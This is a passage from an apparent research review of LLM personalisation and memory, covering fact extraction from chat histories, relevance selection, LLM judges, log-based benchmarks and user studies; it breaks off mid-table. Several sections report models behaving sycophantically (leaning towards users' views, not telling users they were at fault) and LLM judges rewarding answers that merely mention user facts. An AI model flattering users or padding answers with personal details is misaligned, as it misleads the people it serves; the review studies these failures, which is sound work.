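Llama-3.3-70B read each user's conversations and listed every personal fact it could infer, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers dropped facts below 0.4 and merged near-duplicates. The annotators then marked each of 1,983 facts about 77 users as accepted, rejected or uncertain. Of these users, 47 came from WildChat and 30 from three synthetic datasets that other researchers had built to test personalisation.

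An additional 22% of the facts from real conversations were uncertain or rejected, compared with the synthetic conversations. This is probably because designers want a synthetic conversation to reveal something about the user, while real people mostly want help with a task that may have little to do with who they are.

GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 doubtful facts by what had gone wrong. More than half (53.9%) were overgeneralisations from thin evidence, such as "is learning French" from one request for a translation. Another 20.3% had no support in the excerpt that the annotators saw, and 16.1% came from confusing the task with the person, as when a fictional cover letter became "has five years of marketing experience". Likewise, if an office manager asks a chatbot to polish a colleague's resignation letter, the manager's profile could wrongly say that they are leaving their job.

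The extraction prompt encouraged such errors by instructing the model to be exhaustive and to infer facts that the user had only implied. The cut-off of 0.4 also let through facts that the prompt's scale described as "weakly implied or uncertain". A stricter prompt would probably have produced fewer bad facts but missed more good ones. The gap between real and synthetic conversations is still informative because the researchers used the same procedure for both.

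*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu et al., 2026) found similar problems in 2,500 other real histories from WildChat. The best models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, reached an F1 score of only 0.67 at extracting facts. All seven memory systems added to GPT-4.1-mini made it worse at telling role-play from facts about the real user.

To deal with bad facts, Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the annotators' labels to flag facts that the conversation did not support. It caught 93% of them, and 59% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.4 caught only 48% when given the same instructions as the annotators. With a prompt that described the common errors, it caught 97%, but only 46% of its flags were correct.

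False alarms do little harm in this design, because a flagged fact goes back to the extracting model for revision and can still be kept, whereas a missed error goes straight into the profile. In a trial with 250 facts, checking and revising raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. Some of that gain may come from replacing facts with less useful ones. For example, "once asked for a French translation" is safer than "is learning French", but an assistant can do much less with it.

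### Choosing which facts matter

Earlier research focused more on assistants that failed to use what users had told them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a test in which a user might mention disliking jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. After ten unrelated exchanges, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time, although a one-sentence reminder raised GPT-4o's score on restaurant questions from 7% to 98%. But PrefEval includes only questions to which a generic answer would probably violate the preference, so a model could score very well by bringing up every known fact about the user in every answer.

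Zhang and colleagues tested for both kinds of mistake. They took 41 requests from a collection of human-written instructions and paired each with four WildChat users, giving 3,969 combinations of a request and a fact. For each combination, the annotators and the five models labelled whether the fact should change the answer in any way, including its tone or level of detail. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%.

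To compare the choices themselves, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, as Lucca did for his inbox. Its formula is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges each mark 20% of the facts as relevant. If they chose at random at that rate, they would both say yes 4% of the time and both say no 64% of the time, so p_e is 0.68. If they agree on 82% of the facts, κ is 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44, which means their agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect.

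| Who is compared | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| People with people | 0.43 |
| Models with models | 0.60 |
| Models with people | 0.30 |

Much of the disagreement between models and people arose because the models chose more facts than people did. If a model marks half of all facts as relevant and a person marks a fifth, they can agree on at most 70% of cases, and κ cannot exceed 0.40, even if the model's selection includes every fact the person chose. The models found most of the facts that people considered relevant, but added many others. The models also agreed closely with one another, so using several of them as a panel risks repeating the same bias.

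The instructions asked for a yes if a fact would change the answer in any way. The models may have applied this more literally than the people did, which could explain part of the gap. But the annotators could see the models' votes while they worked. If those votes influenced them, people working alone would have disagreed with the models even more.

The table compares each model's selection with the majority vote of the three annotators. It includes two models that the researchers trained on such votes.

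| Model | Relevant facts it found | Share of its chosen facts that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.9% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.4% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 94.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa, after training | 60.5% | 60.8% |

Training made the selection much more cautious. Qwen3-4B was trained in much the same way as LongNAP. It made five attempts at each decision, and training favoured those that matched the human majority. In one example, the user asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and one fact about the user was that they are creative. Before training, the model labelled this fact relevant because a creative person might like more examples. After training, its reasoning was that the question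 asked for a basic definition, which would be the same for anyone.

Since only about a fifth of the facts were relevant, a system that rejected all of them would have been right about 80% of the time. The five larger models were right 53–72% of the time, and the two trained selectors 86–87%. The trained selectors are therefore only modestly more accurate than rejecting every fact, and they miss about a third or more of the relevant ones. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers held out only five of the 41 requests to test the RoBERTa selector. And a selector trained on three people's majority vote learns their threshold for relevance, which may not be the user's.

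Searching by similarity did worse than asking a model, with an F1 score of 0.38 using embeddings and 0.24 using word matching, compared with 0.43–0.52 for the five larger models. A fact can be relevant to a request without resembling it. For example, "Is new to programming" should change the answer to a question about sorting a list.

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case in which models had to infer a synthetic user's personality from everyday conversations and then choose a suitable way for that user to cope with distress. Putting the full history in the prompt lowered the average accuracy of six models from 21.5% to 18.4%, while using a summary instead raised it to 24.2%. But the answers scored as correct were based on average links between personality and coping, so they may not fit any particular person.

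### Writing the answer

For the last step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only facts that most annotators had marked as relevant, so mistakes in earlier steps could not affect the answers. The annotators compared 80 personalised answers with generic answers to the same requests, without being told which was which. For each relevant fact, they rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

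In 54.6% of cases, people judged the personalised answer no better than the generic one (an average rating of 3 or lower). This includes ties, so personalisation did not necessarily make most answers worse. The overall average was 3.18, a very slight preference for personalised answers. Personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a little above 3, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 wrote worse answers with the facts than without them.

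The same five models then served as LLM judges. The last column of the table shows how closely each judge's ratings followed the people's average ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
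| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every AI judge overrated personalisation. A developer who relied on Llama's ratings would conclude that personalisation was a clear success, but the human ratings show hardly any benefit.

The low correlations are less bad than they look, because the annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.33 with one another. If annotators are interchangeable, a fourth annotator's ratings should correlate at about 0.44 with the average of these three. Llama and Claude come fairly close to that, so they rank the answers almost as well as another stranger would, but their ratings are too high overall.

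### Why some judges reward visible personalisation

Some answers open with a personal reference, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", and then continue much as a generic answer would. The three open-weight AI judges tended to give higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user. Human ratings differed by only 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 rated such answers 0.07 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower.

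One probable reason for the bias is that a mention is easy to detect. The judge's prompt contains a fact about the user and two answers, and a sentence that repeats the fact is obvious evidence that an answer used it. Good personalisation can be very hard to notice. An answer for an experienced programmer might leave out the explanation of what a loop is, and a judge would have to work out what is missing and why.

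The models' own writing habits may also contribute. Models that mentioned facts more often in their own answers tended to give more credit for mentions when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude had the lowest rate, mentioning facts in only 5% of its answers. This is suggestive at best, because there were only five models. Favouring mentions also can't explain all the inflated ratings, since GPT-5.4 and Claude overrated personalisation too, without favouring mentions.

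The bias would do more harm in training than in testing, because training a model on such a judge's scores would reward it for inserting the user's job or hobbies into its answers. LongNAP's training also used a judge, but that judge compared each prediction with what the user did. For an open-ended answer to a new question, there is no record of user behaviour to compare against.

Zhang and colleagues tried to replace the judges with reward models trained on the human ratings, the only fix that did not work well. Three small models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with people, no better than the stronger judges. They had only 367 rated examples to learn from, each combining a fact with a pair of answers. The annotators also disagreed a good deal, so the researchers suggest training a separate reward model for each user, which would need ratings from the users themselves.

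Judges can also fail to notice when an answer should have been personalised but wasn't. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 scenarios in which the right use of the user's history was known in advance. In one, a user first wanted only online options but later said a mix of online and in-person was better, so an answer that kept to online options would be out of date. The table shows how often people and three of the judges recognised each kind of error in 100 of the scenarios.

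| Judge | Too little use of the history | Too much use | Good answers wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |

People were far better at noticing when an answer ignored something relevant, but not clearly better at noticing overuse, and they missed nearly half of the overuse errors. This complicates using strangers as the standard, because an outsider may see nothing wrong with a personal reference that doesn't belong in the answer.

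The models often detected an error but misidentified it. They labelled 26.6% of the answers that used too little history as using too much. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so finding the information was not the main difficulty. When a judge was given the good and bad answers side by side, it picked the good one 89% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' judges were also given two answers side by side and still overrated personalisation, but neither answer in their experiment contained a planted error.

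### What users say about their own memories

In two studies, the users themselves were the judges. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT conversations and recent experiences, then compared about 1,000 pairs of answers to questions from their own histories. Answers that used their memories were not consistently better than answers that didn't, and in some cases people strongly preferred the answer that didn't. This supports the main finding of Zhang and colleagues and avoids their study's greatest weakness, because these judges knew what was true about themselves and what they had wanted.

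*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) reports on 20 people who used ChatGPT for software tasks. They generally liked personalisation when it saved them effort or brought in information the task needed. Some who were planning software found it unhelpful because they already knew what they wanted. Fourteen participants looked through the memories ChatGPT had saved about them, and their concerns included privacy and whether the memories were appropriate to keep. Some distinguished between memories about a project and memories about themselves. It is harder for an assistant to respect that distinction when both kinds are mixed in one list of facts.

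### Tests of newer models

Later tests include models released since the study, and some of these tests penalise unwanted personalisation. *OP-Bench* (2026), for example, includes questions on topics outside a user's stored preferences and counts any personal reference in the answers as a mistake.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 200 simulated users built from anonymised social media activity. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%. Five of the tests measured restraint, such as not bringing up a user's divorce in an unrelated answer. On these, GPT-5.5 averaged 80% with the whole history in its prompt, 78% with a written summary, and 72% with Mem0, a commercial memory product that uses retrieval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with a summary (77%) than with the whole history (66%). The same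 memory system can evidently make one model more tactful and another less so, and developers need to test each combination of model and memory system. Language models did much of the scoring, so the doubts about LLM judges apply here too.

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion over periods of up to 120 days. In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread. Zhang and colleagues had selected requests and users that seemed likely to match, so their figure of 20% for relevant facts is probably much higher than it would be in ordinary use.

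When a reply depended on past messages, the furthest one needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back. Supplying the right messages improved these replies by 0.46 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but those messages were hard to find. A model used to detect which messages needed memory identified six out of 40 and wrongly flagged 40 others. Replies written with ten past messages chosen by word matching were no better than those written with no context.

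Behnam and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash read each person's full history and describe that person's character. The three systems recovered 86–89% of the entries in a reference description, but only 56–59% of what they wrote matched it. This resembles the overgeneralising that Zhang and colleagues found in much older models. However, some of the unmatched statements could be true. Models had drafted the reference before people reviewed it, and the three systems agreed with one another more than with the reference.

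The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers labelled the same ten retrieved messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even in replies that didn't need it. A developer whose assistant mentions the user's past too often could therefore start by changing the label, which requires no training.

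## Using logs of purchases, travel and searches

A log of bookings, payments and searches contains only actions, whereas users in a conversation describe their situation in words. An assistant using a log therefore has to work out what those actions mean for a new request. Two tests from 2026 use such logs. In one, the model gives advice, and in the other it has to pick the product that a shopper went on to buy.

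### Advice based on 12 weeks of records

*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 150 simulated users. Each user has about 950 records from 12 weeks, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. Each asks two questions about journeys, hotels or public services. Of the 300 questions, 188 need records from at least two of the four areas.

Real logs are private and full of gaps, so the researchers had a language model write simulated ones. The model expanded a real person's demographic details into a profile, planned the person's weeks and days, and then filled in the records. At each stage it imitated anonymised records from a large service platform. The researchers later removed these records. To check the result, they compared how much simulated and real users spent, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The difference was 0.105, compared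 with 0.330 when the model had no real records to imitate and 0.037 between two groups of real people.

In the paper's example, a user asks for boarding tips at 06:42. The log contains a domestic flight from Shanghai at 08:35, a sunscreen spray bought at the airport at 06:18, and a child-themed family room at a nearby hotel. Without the log, a model gave generic advice, such as arriving two hours early. With the log, its answer included a warning that a spray bottle over 100 ml would have to go in checked baggage, tips for flying with a child, and advice to clear security by 07:15.

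An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, gives each answer two scores from 1 to 5. Coverage measures whether the answer deals with everything the question and the records call for, such as the short time left. Depth measures whether the records change the advice. An answer that mentions the user's flight and then gives standard tips gets at most 3 for depth, because the same tips would suit someone else. An answer that makes one step of inference gets a 4, and one that combines several records, such as the flight and the spray, gets a 5. The generic answer scored 2 on both measures and the personalised one scored 5.

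That perfect score also rewards a guess. A family room suggests a child, but a couple might have booked it because it was the last room available. The traveller is invented, so no one can confirm which is true.

### Finding the right records and using them

The table shows the average of the two scores under five conditions.

| What the model received | Average of 19 models | Gemini Flash | Kimi-K2.6 | Qwen3-0.6B |
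|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 2.16 | 2.25 | 2.27 | 1.81 |
| The whole log | 3.05 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 1.81 |
| Only the relevant records | 3.44 | 4.02 | 4.07 | 2.41 |
| 30 retrieved records | 2.76 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 2.06 |
| 50 facts from a compressed memory | 2.55 | 2.90 | 2.97 | 1.87 |

The best score was 3.90 with the whole log and 4.07 with only the relevant records. With the records already selected, models don't have to search the log, so the large differences in their scores, from 2.41 to 4.07, reflect how well each model uses the evidence. Gemini Flash gained only 0.12 points from having the records selected for it and was still almost a full point short of the maximum. The strongest models therefore seem to have more trouble using the records than finding them.

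Part of the difficulty is combining records from different areas of life. When a question needed records from several areas and Kimi-K2.6 received them from only one, its score fell from 4.14 to 3.11. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the judge's checklist still included points that depended on the missing records. It is fairer to compare scores when the models had all the records they needed. In that case, Kimi-K2.6 scored higher on questions that drew on several areas than on those that drew on one (4.14 against 3.96), while the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored lower (2.32 against 2.56).

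Larger models did not reliably do better. With the whole log, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 2.42, below the 14-billion (2.60) and 8-billion (2.56) versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 3.24, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is less than a fifth of its size, scored 3.57. Size did matter at the bottom of the range, where the 0.6-billion-parameter model gained nothing from the whole log.

All these scores depend heavily on language models, which wrote the logs, drafted the scoring criteria and judged the answers. People checked each question and its evidence, but the pipeline could "retrieve or synthesize" the records that a good answer would need, so every question has useful records behind it, which is not true of real requests. The judge's instructions warn against rewarding answers that merely mention the user's data, a bias that Zhang, Liu and August found in some LLM judges. On 40 answers,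 the judge's rankings agreed with those of human annotators 76.6% of the time. But the annotators were outsiders too, so LUNAR is better evidence of which models use a log than of whether people would want the resulting advice.

### Raw records or compressed memory

The last two rows of the table compare retrieval of raw records with Mem0, which has a language model turn each batch of ten records into short facts before retrieving any. Raw records did better with all 19 models, by 0.21 points on average. A likely reason is that the short facts leave out details. For example, "buys sunscreen" omits that the user bought a spray at the airport 24 minutes before asking about boarding.

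The two methods also used different embedding models, so compression may not explain the whole gap. For 16 of the 19 models, both methods did worse than supplying the whole log. When someone asks about boarding, similarity search probably finds the flight, but it is unlikely to find the spray or the hotel room.

Studies of past conversations provide cleaner comparisons. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) kept the language model and the embedding model the same and changed only what the system stored. The system answered 77.9% of questions correctly from raw text, 72.2% from extracted facts and 70.1% from summaries. The search method mattered more. Averaged over the three kinds of storage, accuracy was 57.1% with keyword search and 77.2% when a language model reranked the results of two searches.

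In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems in seven settings, and plain retrieval from raw text ranked first in six. Replacing the raw text with extracted facts cut retrieval's overall score on one benchmark from 48.3% to 28.7%. The largest drop, from 47.7% to 15.4%, was on tasks in which the model had to learn from examples in the history, probably because extraction broke the examples up. This matters for an assistant that learns from an inbox, because each email and the user's response to it form such an example.

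Raw text does not always work better than extracted facts. In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, Sharma and Lall (2026) found that raw text roughly matched extracted facts when the prompt had room for only a few items, and that extracted facts gave more accurate answers when there was more room. Their extraction system also kept a source quote with each fact, which may have preserved some detail that other systems lose.

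A summary can also work better than raw records if a model learns what to include. *MemRerank* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the purchase histories of real Amazon customers to rank search results. Each ranking scores 100 divided by the rank of the product the customer bought, or zero if it is outside the top ten.

| Purchase history given to the ranking model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.71 |
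| Summary by GPT-5.5 | 6.97 |
| Facts from Mem0 | 7.07 |
| Raw history | 7.15 |
| Summary by a small model trained for this task | 8.00 |

The scores are low partly because the initial search found the purchased product for only 32% of requests. During training, the small model was rewarded when its summary helped the ranking model choose the right product, so it learned which details were useful. GPT-5.5, though far more capable, had to guess which details to include. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the raw records, and to train any model that summarises them on the decisions the summaries will support.

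### Personalisation and tact

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate how well each answer respected the user's privacy, from 1 to 5. They told it to penalise answers most heavily for labelling the user ("You tend toward budget-conscious choices"), then for listing records that the answer did not need, and then for lecturing. Models that personalised more tended to score lower for privacy. But of the ten models that averaged above 3 for personalisation, six, including Kimi-K2.6, also scored above 3 for privacy, while the other four, including Gemini Flash, did not.

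This rating measures tact rather than data protection, since every model had already received the user's entire log. Even tact is hard to combine with a high personalisation score. In the boarding example, the answer that earned full marks begins by telling the user which terminal they are in and what they bought there at 06:18.

### Choosing between similar products

In *APeB*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used real logs from a video platform with a built-in shop. They selected 5,648 shopping trips in which someone searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within 30 minutes of the first search. A model receives one of the searches, the person's records from the previous 60 days, and a list of about 14 products, and has to rank the purchased product first. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

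Similar tests often draw the other products at random, which makes the task much easier. Suppose the search is "campus ootd" (outfit of the day) and the choices are a shirt, a face cream and a phone charger. A model that understands the words will pick the shirt without knowing anything about the shopper. APeB's harder version uses products the shopper viewed on the same trip, at least nine of them from the same category as the purchase. The model then has to choose among shirts, and the search words help much less.

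The researchers compared language models with UniSAR, a recommender trained on past searches and purchases. The table shows how often each ranked the purchased product first. A vague search is the shopper's first relevant search, and a specific search is a later one that describes the product, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

| Search and alternatives | UniSAR | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
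| Vague search, random alternatives | 81.3% | 84.8% | 95.9% |
| Vague search, same trip, no history | 14.1% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Vague search, same trip, with history | 25.9% | 22.7% | 25.6% |
| Specific search, same trip, no history | 18.3% | 30.4% | 33.4% |
| Specific search, same trip, with history | 29.2% | 35.8% | 37.4% |

When the alternatives were random products, GPT-5.2 beat UniSAR by almost 15 points because it was better at ruling out products that did not fit the search. When the alternatives came from the same trip, GPT-5.2 scored 0.3 points lower than UniSAR, a gap too small to mean much. The shopper's history added 11.8 points to UniSAR's score but only 1.8 to GPT-5.2's. UniSAR had learned from many purchases how a shopper's past relates to their next choice, while GPT-5.2 had to work this out from the prompt. Newer models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 25.4% and Gemini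 3 Pro 24.1%.

Language models still did better when the search was specific, and they were still better at narrowing down the choice. After a vague search, GPT-5.2 put the purchased product in its top five 78.3% of the time, compared with 59.2% for UniSAR.

The same weakness appears in education. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (Jdidou, 2026) tested whether language models with up to seven billion parameters could predict a student's next exercise. The models looked competent when the wrong options were random, but matching words with the last exercise's name worked about as well. When the wrong options were plausible next steps in the course, the models fell close to chance on two datasets. On two others, they did much worse than a simple rule based on which exercise usually comes next.

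### What the shopper's history added

Yang and colleagues ran a form of wrong-user control on 500 trips to check whether it mattered whose history the models saw. They showed models the purchased product alongside one of the alternatives and asked which the shopper had bought. GPT-5.2 was right 83.1% of the time with the shopper's own history, 68.1% with another person's and 70.8% with none. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern. The wrong history did little harm, so most of the gap between the right and wrong histories came from the benefit of the right one. In Romanova and colleagues' news test, most of the gap came from the harm done by the wrong history.

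Some of that benefit may not reflect taste. The researchers did not match the other person's history by topic, and a shopper's own records may include earlier views of the same brand or even the same product.

A 12-point gain in these pairs is compatible with a gain of only 1.8 points in how often the purchased product ranks first. At 71% accuracy, about four of 13 alternatives would rank above the purchased product, and at 83%, about two still would. The history would therefore move the purchase from roughly fifth place to third, which helps a shopper looking at a list but not an assistant that has to buy one item.

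In another test on 500 trips, shuffling the histories lowered the share of purchases ranked first from 24.2% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 22.7% to 20.5% for Qwen3. Each drop is only about 11 purchases. Neither model did better with 240 records than with 60. In a small test with 50 shoppers, *Less is More* (Chauhan and Venkateswarlu, 2026) likewise found that 50 past purchases predicted the next one no better than five.

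Part of the problem is that the log may not contain the reason for a choice. On 100 trips with vague searches, people who studied the records but did not know the shopper ranked the right product first 34% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. With specific searches, the figures were 40% and 38%. The models could improve somewhat, but even the people were usually wrong.

Rewriting the vague search helped a little. GPT-4.1 used 20 of the shopper's past records to turn "cloves, rosemary for haircare" into "rosemary hair growth oil", the kind of product the shopper then bought. Methods that took the original words literally had favoured raw herbs. Rewriting added an average of 1.7 points across eight models, while GPT-5.2 gained 11.8 points when given the shopper's own specific search. Shoppers probably learned some of what they wanted by browsing, so asking them a question at the start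 would not recover all of that difference. It might still help more than further analysis of the log.

### What a purchase can show

APeB covers one platform, and its shoppers were unusually active, with at least five interactions on each of the previous 30 days. Every shopping trip ended in a quick purchase, so the test excludes people who took a week to decide or bought nothing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases depend partly on which products the platform displayed and which were in stock. A model can therefore be marked wrong for choosing a product the shopper would have preferred.

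Jdidou measured how far a platform's own decisions can shape a log. In eight sets of education records, simple predictors whose only information about a student was their last activity achieved 81% to 100% of the best method's accuracy. In a simulation where the platform chose most of the exercises, a recommender given exactly what each student needed scored lower than ones that copied the platform. Shoppers have more freedom than students with assigned exercises, but a model trained to predict their purchases could also learn the shop's promotions as if they were the shoppers' preferences.

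## How personalised answers affect their users

An assistant could predict a person's choices accurately and still be bad for them, for example by making them reluctant to ask anyone else for advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, looked for such effects in a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind. Each day, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to a chatbot about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or plan a difficult conversation.

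The researchers assigned people at random to one of three versions. The control version had no information about the user. The memory version received a summary of the user's earlier conversations. The survey version received a summary of a questionnaire about the user's personality, values, work and life events.

### Five days of advice

The results are effect sizes, written d:

d = b / s

Here b is the estimated difference or change, and s is the standard deviation of the variation the statistical model doesn't explain. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The first table covers the questions people answered every day. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

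| Daily measure | Change per day | Memory against control, day one | Survey against control, day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19* | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Depth of conversation, as users saw it | 0.12* | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Competence of the chatbot | 0.15* | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | 0.12* | – | – |
| Appropriateness of its answers | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Willingness to follow its advice | 0.08* | −0.35* | −0.41* |

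Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. Closeness rose by 0.19 a day, or about 0.76 between the first day and the fifth, and it rose about as fast in the control group as in the others. Some of the daily changes may reflect the topics, which also changed from day to day.

Both personalised versions made people less willing to follow advice on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise, which only these two versions received, may have changed the advice. Memory cannot explain the first-day effect, because the memory version had no stored information yet. The survey group's gap then narrowed by 0.05 a day, which would halve it by day five.

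The second table compares the groups at the end of the study.

| Final measure | Memory against control | Survey against control |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot personalised its answers | 0.67* | 0.79* |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Self-disclosure questionnaire | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
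| Comfort asking friends | No significant difference | 0.25 |
| Comfort asking experts | No significant difference | 0.29* |
| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Creepiness of the chatbot | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Liking for the chatbot | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Belief that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23* | −0.16* |
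| The same for care | −0.16* | −0.03 |
| The same for friendship | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| The same for sharing intimate information | −0.09 | −0.11 |

In the test of over-reliance, participants listed new uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Personalisation did not make them accept impossible suggestions more often. The memory group did accept plausible suggestions more often, but this was reasonable.

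More worryingly, people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, while the survey group's comfort with friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a memory resembles a human confidant, whereas one that draws on a questionnaire is recognisably a machine. But users of the control version, which had no memory, showed the same decline. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show that the conversations caused the decline.

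People may also unknowingly reveal more to a chatbot with a memory. The groups reported sharing similar amounts, but the number of personal disclosures the researchers counted in their messages rose faster in the memory group, by an extra 0.08 a day. The average was 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference just short of significance (d = 0.25). With this design, such details can go into the next day's summary and make later answers even more personal.

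With about 330 people per group, most of the final effect sizes are uncertain by roughly 0.16 in either direction. Large effects of personalisation over five days are therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed small ones. Some of the significant results may be due to chance, because the researchers corrected for multiple testing only on the outcomes they had registered in advance. The survey group's greater comfort with experts remained significant after that correction.

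A second experiment also found no sign that tailoring increases reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether a fictional city should approve a flood-barrier budget that experts had recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. For some participants, it explained its points through their own work, studies or hobbies. This tailoring made the assistant less persuasive when its tone was neutral, and did not detectably change how many people reversed their decision. In every version, including those without tailoring, most people who had first approved the budget went on to reject it.

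### What a profile does to the answers

People's reactions are only part of the picture, because users rarely see the answer they would have received without personalisation. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* compares the two directly. Its test, PRISK, gave 13 models questions with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memories, or with both. It has three measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better:

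- Irrelevant personalisation means bringing up personal details that the question does not call for. An LLM judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale the rating. In one case, a user asked what GDP measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly, then compared GDP to crime statistics because the user was a retired police officer.
- Narrowing of preferences means leaving out options that would be useful to the user. The score is the share of those options that the answer includes. When users asked about side incomes, models steered young people towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and omitted consulting for people in poor health.
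- Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The judge rates how far an answer leans towards the user's views, compared with a general answer. One user who disliked German idealism asked for an assessment of Hegel, and GPT-5.4 replied that "Hegel often seems to turn insight into fog".

| Average score | No user information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
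| Narrowing | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The paper reports average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% from the first column to the last. These are percentage points lost on the scales, not shares of answers that went wrong. The narrowing scale measures the share of options useful to the user that an answer included, which averaged 81.3% without personal information and 39.6% with it.

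Memories did less damage than profiles, perhaps partly because the profile was always in the prompt, while a router could leave memories out if it classified a question as not needing them. Results also varied widely between models. With both profiles and memories, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 on irrelevant personalisation and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

A lower score does not always mean a worse answer. Someone who asks for ideas may prefer four that suit them to a list of fifteen, yet the shorter answer would score worse on narrowing. Human annotators rated the answers' usefulness from 1 to 5. With both kinds of information, the average rose from 3.1 to 3.6 on the questions about irrelevant personalisation. It fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 on narrowing and from 3.9 to 3.8 on sycophancy. The annotators were not the users, however, and, like users, they may be satisfied with an answer because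 they don't know what it left out.

When models were asked to consider first whether they needed the personal information, they mostly stopped making irrelevant references to it. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on this measure rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The same step raised GPT-5.4-mini's narrowing score only from 39.1 to 45.4, still far below the 86.5 it scored without any user information. It is easier for a model to leave out an irrelevant remark than to restore options it never considered.

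### Memory and sycophancy

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real histories, whereas the memories in PRISK came from invented conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary requests, about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from posts by Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user was at fault.

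| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with the conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
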